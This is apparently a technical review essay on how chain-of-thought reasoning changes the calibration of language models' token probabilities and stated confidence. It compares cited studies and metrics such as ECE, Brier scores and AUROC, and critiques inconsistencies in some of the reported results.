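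The probabilities rose more for wrong answers partly because they had more room to rise. If a model gives its right answers 0.95 on average, that average can rise by at most 0.05, whereas an average of 0.70 for wrong answers can rise by 0.30. The wrong answers with and without reasoning also come from partly different questions, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Still, confident wrong answers became more common with reasoning, and someone who uses the probability to decide which answers to check is most likely to miss these.

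Reasoning raised the models' confidence in nearly every subject. The biggest increases were mostly in the sciences, where reasoning helps most, although "global facts" was also among the top ten. In history and moral disputes, reasoning changed accuracy little and often lowered it, but it made the models considerably more confident in their wrong answers.

In one example, a model had to say in which of two scenarios the narrator does something clearly wrong. In the first, the narrator tells a two-year-old "Get out of here and never come back!", and in the second, the narrator spends the grocery money on cannabis. The model wrote that only the second was wrong and chose the matching letter. The mistake was in the reasoning, several sentences before the letter, so the letter's probability couldn't reflect it.

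### When reasoning doesn't change the answer

Expected calibration error got worse in five of the seven models. It improved in GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.21 to 0.18. This might suggest that reasoning improves calibration in stronger models, but there is a simpler explanation. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the gaps add up to

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

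so ECE falls whenever accuracy rises by more than confidence. Suppose a model's accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.86 and its mean confidence from 0.93 to 0.97. Its ECE then falls from 0.13 to 0.11, the same change as GPT-4o's, even though the model has become more confident. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, make this point about comparisons between models in general: the more accurate model can get a better calibration score without being any better at judging when it is right.

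*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE mostly measures accuracy when all the confidence scores fall within a narrow range.

Fu and colleagues also calculated ECE on only the questions where a model chose the same letter under both prompts. The model's accuracy on these questions is the same with and without reasoning, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. On this subset, ECE rose in all seven models, including the two from OpenAI.

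Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. When a model chooses the same letter with and without reasoning, that agreement is evidence that the letter is right. For example, if a model is right on 70% of its direct answers overall but on 80% of those that reasoning confirms, raising its confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 on the confirmed answers would improve its calibration. ECE rose instead, so the models became more confident than the agreement justified.

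The subset excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer, which is where reasoning can help most. When the direct answer was wrong, confidence rose more if reasoning led to the correct answer than if the answer after reasoning was also wrong. The increase was therefore somewhat related to correctness, but not enough to keep the models calibrated.

The Brier scores from this experiment are not comparable with those for yes-or-no forecasts, because they are multi-class scores, which add up the squared errors over all the options:

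$$\text{Brier}_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of option $k$ on question $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that assigns 0.25 to each of four options scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. With the yes-or-no formula, a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

### Why token probabilities approach 1 after a chain of thought

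Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. A model could write many different chains for the same question, so under a reasoning prompt its overall probability of giving answer $a$ is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

A single run produces one chain, and the token probability at the end of it is just one of the terms $P(a \mid x, z)$. Suppose that 70% of the chains give answer A a probability of 0.98 and the other 30% give it 0.02. The average is

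$$0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.02 \approx 0.69$$

but no run ever reports 0.69. Most of them report 0.98 for A. If the remaining chains favour B just as strongly, every run reports 0.98 for whichever letter it picks, and nothing in a single run reveals that others would have ended differently.

This can make a model badly overconfident in a single run even if its average estimate across runs is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that on questions like this one, A is right 69% of the time and B 31%, and that the chain the model writes gives no further information about which is right. A single run is then right with probability $0.70 \times 0.69 + 0.30 \times 0.31$, or about 0.58, but the model reports 0.98.

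The bias doesn't depend on these numbers. The average of the highest probabilities in the individual chains can't be lower than the highest probability in the average:

$$\sum_z P(z \mid x)\,\max_a P(a \mid x, z) \;\ge\; \max_a P(a \mid x)$$

The two sides are equal only if all the chains favour the same answer. Otherwise, the confidence from a single run will on average be higher than the model's overall distribution supports, even if the reasoning is worthless.

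The individual terms tend to be close to 0 or 1 because the chain has usually reached an answer before the model writes the letter. In the sample question about the car, the working ends with 360 km in 5 hours being 72 km/h, which is option b. The model will then give "b" a probability close to 1. If the arithmetic were wrong, it would be just as confident in whichever option matched the result. Fu and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, saying that the model predicts the letter from text that already supports it.

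A model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. When asked which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, one model described all four as symptoms but still chose the correct letter.

In the example with A and B, a direct prompt might give A a probability of 0.45 or 0.85 instead of 0.69. To give 0.69, the network would have to predict, without writing anything, how often its own reasoning would lead to each answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can often do this for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a hard mathematics problem, where it doesn't know the answer until it has worked it out.

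The increase that Fu and colleagues measured could thus have two sources. Reasoning may have changed the model's average estimate, and a probability read after a single chain does not show how much the chains disagree. Separating these effects would require many chains for each question.

The average over chains can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They found that base models, which have been trained only to continue text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models were underconfident when they used chain of thought on grade-school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the chains reached it. Averaging over several chains therefore removes one source of overconfidence but does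 not guarantee calibration.

### Hiding the answer in the chain

If token probabilities rise because the chain already contains the answer, removing the answer from the chain should undo much of the effect. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer in its chain, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of that answer.

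They measured discrimination by how quickly errors disappear as the least confident answers are discarded. The score is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if confidence ranks the answers perfectly.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Chain of thought | 0.14 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Chain with equally many random tokens masked | 0.21 |

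Reasoning removed most of the information in the probabilities, and masking the answer restored nearly all of it. The final answers were the same in all three conditions with a reasoning chain, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The results were harder to interpret for mathematics questions, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps necessary for the solution.

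Welch and colleagues also found that token probabilities rose by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. Confidence was higher when the reasoning chain mentioned the answer more often, even if that answer was wrong. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the increase.

In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the probability signal saturates once the model has put its answer into words. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures it earlier, by cutting off each chain of reasoning at 90% of its length and asking for an answer at that point. The probabilities were still graded, and accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy after the full chain, so most of the useful reasoning had apparently taken place by then.

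### "Explaining is believing"

Fu and colleagues compare their result with the finding that people become more confident in an answer when they explain it. They also suggest that reasoning may do harm in subjects like history because it draws less on the experience a model gained in training. They cite a study of medical exams in which quick, intuitive answers did well.

The resemblance to people may be superficial. In the human experiments, people reported how likely something seemed to them, whereas the probability of a letter measures how likely the model is to write it next, which can be nearly certain just because the letter completes the text. The masking experiment also fits copying better than persuasion. If the arguments in a chain had persuaded the model, they should still have done so with the answer masked, since most of their text remained. This isn't conclusive, because masking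 also weakens the arguments, and the experiment used a different model and questions about images.

People in the explanation experiments typically received a hypothesis and then explained why it might be true. A model that reasons first is supposed to reach its answer through that reasoning, although in practice it may be justifying an answer it was already inclined to give. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the similarity between people and models, and they call for a matched study of both.

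### Newer models

Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and the other six models from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on the flagship models of late 2026. Doing so would require access to token probabilities and a way to turn reasoning off. Several studies have repeated parts of it on other recent models.

Welch and colleagues come closest, because they too changed only the prompt. They found the same pattern in Gemma 3, InternVL3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, all released in 2025. On expert-level exam questions presented as images, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 38% to 46% but lowered the discrimination score of its token probabilities from 0.45 to 0.12. A version of the model trained to reason reached 57% accuracy and a score of 0.36 on these questions. On the other three sets of questions, however, its token probabilities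 discriminated even less well than the prompted model's.

Müller and colleagues tested reasoning models on MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the spread of probability across answers differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one answer letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still spread it over several, and were calibrated at least as well as their base models. Müller and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options in their chains of thought, while the other two commit to one early. If so, a chain of thought produces near-certainty only when it settles firmly on one answer.

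They also found that many chat models put almost all the probability on one letter without any reasoning. Base models did this much less, which suggests that the cause is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. A token probability of 0.99 therefore doesn't always result from a chain of thought.

It is less clear whether the more spread-out probabilities are informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and a large Qwen3 with thinking off. Their token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. In Gemini 3 Flash and the same Qwen3 with thinking on, correctness typically explained less than 1% of the variation in token probability. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread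 along the whole chain, so the final token captures only a small part of it, as the average over chains would suggest. This seems to conflict with the good calibration that Müller and colleagues report for Qwen3, but the two studies used different questions and may have read the probabilities at different points.

Accuracy also affects calibration scores in newer models. Yang and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking settings of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, using confidence measures other than the probability of a letter. One of their methods, which resembles the same-answer test, keeps only the questions that both settings got right or both got wrong. With stated probabilities, this changed which setting looked better calibrated in up to half of the comparisons, and reweighting the answers to equalise accuracy did so in up to 60%. Some of the apparent improvement in calibration from thinking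 came from getting more answers right.

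## Quiz questions and models trained to reason

Trivia questions largely avoid this problem, because reasoning seldom changes whether a model answers them correctly. If accuracy stays the same, better calibration can't come from getting more answers right. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on two sets of trivia questions and four sets of exam questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

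This is the strongest result in favour of reasoning, but the ordinary models also reasoned, because they were prompted to. Only the follow-up tests include direct estimates.

### Ten phrases for confidence

All the models have about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and QwQ) belong to the same family as the ordinary model Qwen2.5-Instruct. GLM-Z1 is paired with GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5, and Qwen3's thinking mode with its own non-thinking mode.

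Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set. The trivia questions came from TriviaQA and from NonambigQA, a collection of questions that each have one clear answer. The exam questions came from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

The prompt had three steps: reason to an answer, review that reasoning to judge confidence in the answer, and choose one of the ten phrases, such as "Highly likely" for 0.8–0.9. Three of the reasoning models usually skipped the second step, so Yoon and colleagues inserted a sentence that made them do it.

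These are the TriviaQA results for three of the pairs:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.175 | 0.763 |

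Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence phrases for more than 80% of the questions, although it got only 72% right. R1-Distill used a wider range, and when its confidence was above 60%, it closely matched its accuracy. But R1-Distill rarely gave a confidence below 55%, which hurt its calibration on NonambigQA, where it got only about half the answers right. Its ECE there was 0.195, compared with 0.297 for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

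Better calibration didn't require more accurate answers. GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The source of the improvement differs between pairs. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is equally large in every bin, the reliability term of the Brier score is the square of the ECE. On that assumption, better calibration accounts for $0.129^2 - 0.042^2 \approx 0.015$ of the 0.019 by which R1-Distill's Brier score is lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, so recalibrating Qwen2.5-Instruct might have achieved nearly as much. By the same calculation, better calibration accounts for only 0.006 of GLM-Z1's 0.017 improvement. The rest comes from higher accuracy and better discrimination, which recalibration can't supply.

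### How far to trust the count

In the three comparisons that a reasoning model didn't win, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tends to state 95% confidence when the answer it worked out is among the options. When it isn't, the model picks the closest option and states 85%. These two values separate right from wrong answers fairly well, even though both are usually too high. The count of three seems to leave out ECE on the exam questions. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1-Distill had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094), which would make a fourth exception.

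The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all four measures and all six question sets, 24 figures in all. Two different networks wouldn't match this closely by chance, so one set is almost certainly a copy of the other. Leaving out the six duplicated comparisons would reduce the count to 27 of 30, still a clear majority. But Qwen3 is the only pair in which both sides are the same network, and its main results may be QwQ's.

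The advantage of thinking mode doesn't depend on the duplicated figures. Yoon and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with other ways of expressing confidence. When it chose a phrase with no number attached, thinking mode lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

Much of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration disappeared when the models wrote a bare number such as "0.95", as forecasting prompts usually require. R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, against 0.195 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was worse calibrated than GLM-4, with an ECE of 0.306 against 0.217. Much more of their advantage in discrimination remained. The reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons that used bare numbers, by 0.05 to 0.15. The discrimination result is more useful to someone who plans to recalibrate the numbers.

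### Cutting the chain short

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at different points, in 10% steps from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used only the trivia questions, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy.

The reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily over the chain of thought. For GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA, each additional tenth of the chain lowered ECE by about 0.016 and raised AUROC by about 0.026. R1-Distill's ECE changed about half as much, and its AUROC about a third as much.

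The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best at 0%, before any reasoning, so their direct estimates were better than their reasoned ones. This agrees with what Fu and colleagues found for token probabilities. It also means that the main experiment compared the reasoning models with ordinary models whose estimates the prompt may have made worse.

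At the 0% point, the reasoning models have to answer without reasoning first, so some of the early improvement may come from letting them reason before answering, as they are used to doing.

### Removing the alternatives

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of the chain matter, using R1-Distill. In one chain, about a Danish honour called the Order of the Elephant, the model first suggests Denmark, then lists Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway as alternatives, and returns to Denmark "fairly confident". GPT-4.1 rewrote such chains in two ways. One version kept the steps but removed expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe". The other kept only what supported the final answer, which reduced the example above to a few sentences connecting the honour with the Danish royal family. In a third test, the researchers removed the part where the model assesses its own confidence.

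| What preceded the answer | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of uncertainty | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

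Removing the alternatives worsened calibration the most. With only supporting reasons left, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no chain, though still somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed between the versions with a chain, so it can't explain the difference.

Removing the expressions of uncertainty made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC. On TriviaQA it then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers given 95% were generally right while those given 65% were generally wrong. The hedging seems to have affected how high the probabilities were more than how the answers ranked.

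These two tests overlap, because cutting a chain down to its supporting reasons also removes most of the hedging. On TriviaQA, removing only the hedging raised ECE by 0.067, more than half of the 0.119 increase from shortening the chain. The alternatives probably matter in their own right, because among the edits that kept the assessment of confidence, only removing the alternatives lowered AUROC on both question sets. But the experiment doesn't show exactly how much they matter.

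*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote eight chains for each of 250 problems, and the researchers compared chains for the same problem. In thinking mode, chains in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than chains in which it didn't. Chains that acknowledged uncertainty were right only 1 point more often than those that didn't. A correction changes what the rest of the chain builds on, but a model can write "maybe" without changing its reasoning.

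### Teaching ordinary models to explore

If the form of the reasoning chain is what matters, ordinary models should benefit from imitating it. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's chains into the prompt as examples and tested the ordinary models again. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5, and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. AUROC rose for all three, and the results on NonambigQA followed the same pattern.

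GLM-4's improvement looks larger than it should because the baseline for this test was a version of the prompt that asked for the answer and the confidence in separate turns, which worked poorly for GLM-4. Its best ordinary setting in the main experiment had an ECE of 0.084, and the examples lowered that by about 0.055.

The examples in this test may also have shown the models how much to hedge, so the published abstract overstates the result when it describes the test as "fully isolating" slow thinking as the source of the gains. Still, the test does show that models can benefit without special training.

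When Yoon and colleagues made the reasoning models write more by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought, calibration didn't reliably improve.

### Switching the reasoning off

The first and last rows of the table above give a fair comparison of direct and reasoned estimates, because they show the same model with and without a chain. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised R1-Distill's accuracy only from 0.697 to 0.727, but it cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.042 and improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.157. On NonambigQA, where the direct estimates were much worse, reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.365, which is worse than always giving 0.5, to 0.241.

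Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoned before answering. The model was regularly overconfident when it answered without first writing a long chain of reasoning. Forcing it to write one made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

Podolak and Verma base their explanation on semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty by sampling many answers to a question and checking how much their meanings vary. This works well because it covers a range of answers the model might give. They argue that a long chain of reasoning lets the model do something similar in a single run, by bringing up several candidate answers before it states a probability.

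Both results come from a model that had learned to reason before answering, and newer models don't always show the same benefit. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a question. On TriviaQA, solving the question first barely improved calibration overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration got slightly worse. On logic questions, Claude's calibration got much worse. The two confidence estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because the earlier one is the chance that the model will find the answer. But they should be close on a trivia question, and a strong model may be able to judge whether it knows a fact without writing anything.

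Finlay and colleagues trained their larger model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its average confidence before reasoning was 0.88, both for questions it went on to get right and for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the average was 0.53 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones. Reasoning lowered the model's confidence and made it somewhat informative about whether the answer was right.

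Studies that compare separate models also disagree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports Yoon and colleagues, finding that stated confidence correlated more strongly with correctness in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Reasoning models also made finer distinctions, with multiples of 5% making up 61% of their stated confidences, compared with 91% for chat models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports very similar results for the two kinds of model on three sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA. However, it averages over models and covers several ways of measuring confidence besides stated probabilities, which could hide an advantage specific to some models or measures.

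Reasoning doesn't consistently make models more likely to say they don't know, either. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reasoning models replied "I don't know" to factual questions significantly less often than ordinary ones. The paper links this drawback particularly to small models. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions about videos. Turning thinking on improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary version under standard prompts.

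### Exploring and justifying

Distinguishing token probabilities from stated ones makes these results easier to reconcile with the overconfidence on exam questions. Once a chain of reasoning reaches the answer "Cleisthenes", the token probability of that name will be close to 1. The model still has to output either "Highly likely" or "Almost certain", and doubts written earlier in the chain can affect which it outputs.

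Stated confidence and token probabilities carry partly different information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Stated confidence can become inflated with longer thinking too, as *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found for questions about expert uncertainty.

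The other part of the explanation is the kind of chain. In an *exploring chain*, the model considers rival answers and could end with one of them, while in a *justifying chain* it only gives reasons for a single answer. R1-Distill's original chain about the Order of the Elephant is exploring, and the shortened one is justifying. In the experiments of Koriat and his colleagues, people's calibration likewise improved only when they had to write a reason against their answer.

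Considering alternative answers could also reduce the overconfidence that comes from reading a probability after a single chain of reasoning. If 30% of a model's chains would end in answer B, a chain that reaches A without mentioning B contains no sign of this. But if the model seriously considers B before rejecting it, the chain gives it some reason to state a probability of 70% for A instead of 98%.

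Models also favour an answer because it is theirs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice from another model and then gave its final confidence. Showing the model its first answer, rather than hiding it, raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When a chain of reasoning begins with an answer, the model can see that answer while it writes the rest, which may push it to justify the answer.

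Longer chains often go with lower confidence, which seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning inflates it. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which uses tasks with several valid solutions, models with short chains stayed confident as the tasks got harder and they missed more of the solutions, while models with long chains became less confident. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of the chain as a measure of confidence and finds that it works about as well as the model's stated confidence. A model that decides when to stop tends to write more when a question is difficult, so these results don't show how its confidence would change if it were made to write more about the same question.

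Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, did this by raising the reasoning effort from low to medium to high. Their reasoning models became more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong, and calibration on SimpleQA worsened. None of the settings turned reasoning off, so the result doesn't contradict the improvement Podolak and Verma found over answers given without a long chain. Reasoning may help until the model has considered the plausible answers, and after that mostly add support for the one it has chosen.

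If a model's stated confidence reflects its chain of reasoning, another model should be able to estimate that confidence from the text. Podolak and Verma gave R1's chains to a separate model, which arrived at similar confidence levels. R1 therefore didn't seem to need any information about its own uncertainty beyond what was in the chain.

That also makes the number easy to distort. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) ended a model's reasoning with either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then answer or call a tool for help. Across nine models and two sets of questions, the rate of calls for help was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence. But the changes depended little on whether the model needed help. A median of 42% of the changed decisions changed in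 the right direction, only 2 points more than if the decisions to change had been picked at random. An unfounded "I'm not sure" in a model's reasoning might similarly distort its estimate of its own reliability.

Asking a model to criticize its reasoning afterwards is one way to get more exploration. Mei and colleagues gave a finished reasoning chain back to the model, told it to look for flaws, and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

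## Longer thinking on questions about expert uncertainty

For some questions, the right answer is a degree of uncertainty. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe and colleagues asked models how confident experts were in a scientific statement, and varied how long one of the models could think. That model tended to overstate the experts' confidence even without thinking, and a few hundred tokens of thinking made the overstatement worse.

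The statements came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Many sentences in these reports end with a label such as "(medium confidence)". Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 of these sentences and had models choose between low, medium, high and very high. They ran a similar test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has sorted into five classes, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

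The climate task is hard. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, three college-educated non-experts scored 36.2%, and the best general-purpose language model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on other labelled statements from the reports did better, at 53.7%. Some of this accuracy comes from the wording alone. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label 300 statements instead of labelling them one by one. The program chose "medium" for sentences containing "suggest" and "low" for those containing "unlikely", and got 40.7% right.

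### Thinking budgets and higher labels

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a *thinking budget*, a limit on how many tokens of reasoning it may write. Lacombe and colleagues varied it from 0 to the maximum of 24,576. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to a peak of 45.0% with a budget of at most 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. On cancer hazards, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model could think, and was 62.2% at the maximum.

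The climate test had only 300 statements, so each percentage has a margin of error of more than five points. The early gain was ten statements and could easily be luck. The fall from best to worst was 28 statements, which is harder to dismiss as luck, although comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates it. The drop on cancer hazards is more reliable because that test had over three times as many items.

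To measure overconfidence, the researchers scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and compared the model's average with the experts'. On climate, the model was 6% overconfident without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with 384 tokens of thinking. On cancer hazards, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens. If these are percentages of the experts' average, and that average was 1.5, the change on climate amounts to raising nearly one label in four by one step.

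The paper concludes that overconfidence gets worse with longer thinking, but it gives figures only up to 384 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum. A small budget may also cut the model off before it finishes reasoning, which is a different problem from thinking for too long. That might be why accuracy recovered at the largest budgets.

It isn't clear why thinking would raise the labels. Perhaps a model that reasons about a climate claim mostly writes down reasons to believe it, then treats a plausible claim as well established. This would be another case of a justifying chain.

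### What the experts' labels mean

The "calibration" that Lacombe and colleagues measure is agreement with experts, not with outcomes. The IPCC's confidence labels also aren't probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that a label reflects the quality and amount of the evidence and how much experts agree, and that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". IPCC authors use a separate scale for probabilities, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

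We therefore shouldn't expect any particular share of "medium confidence" statements to turn out true. If a model answers "high" where the authors wrote "medium", it counts as overconfident even if the statement is correct. The answer also doesn't measure the model's confidence that it chose the right label. A model could choose "low" with complete confidence that the authors wrote "low".

The cancer classes are even harder to read as degrees of confidence. IARC grades the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, which it distinguishes from the probability of cancer at a given exposure. Its "not classifiable" class could mean less confidence than "possibly carcinogenic" or no view at all. Lacombe and colleagues explain how they turned the climate labels into numbers but not how they did so for the cancer classes, so the 35.6% figure is hard to interpret.

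### Whether search found the labels

Web search sharply raised accuracy on the climate statements, to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models need better access to evidence more than longer reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that search found the answers. The IPCC publishes its reports online, with each test sentence followed by its label, and the researchers had also posted their dataset publicly online. They don't report checking whether the searches returned the labelled sentences.

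This kind of leak is common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. They estimate that leaks inflated scores by at most 4% on the benchmarks they studied. The IPCC test is unusually exposed, though, because a search for the exact sentence leads to its label. Forecasters can't look up an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so the IPCC result is weak evidence about the value of search in forecasting.

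Search was much less useful when models couldn't copy the answer from a source. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked for statistics that they had calculated from raw data and that didn't appear word for word in published sources, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In a small trial, search made the models' estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled.

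### Thinking budgets and known quantities

These statistics are also a better test of thinking budgets, because the models' uncertainty can be checked against a true value. Hobor and colleagues asked 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Nine reasoning models answered at low, medium and high effort where those settings were available.

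The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort. More effort made the intervals somewhat wider relative to the estimates, but it didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value. The choice of model mattered far more than effort. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% at every level of effort, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 90%.

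On 89% of the questions, DeepSeek's reasoning model at low effort used up its 2,000-token thinking budget before answering. The questions it did answer tended to be easier, so its median error of 5.9% is misleadingly low compared with about 25% at medium and high effort.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath argue that a little reasoning can make calibration worse. They tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because on the eighth day the frog reaches the top before sliding back. They used four prompts, which ranged from asking for no reasoning to asking for a full solution with several approaches. The model then stated its confidence from 0 to 1.

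These are their results, with mean confidence worked out from the accuracy and the gap:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. In ECE, bins with gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in the overall gap:

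$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right| \;\ge\; \left|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b)\right| = \left|\bar{p} - \bar{y}\right|$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the mean confidence and $\bar{y}$ is the accuracy. With heavy reasoning, ECE must therefore be at least 0.245, but the reported value is 0.015. All four reported ECE values are below their lower bounds.

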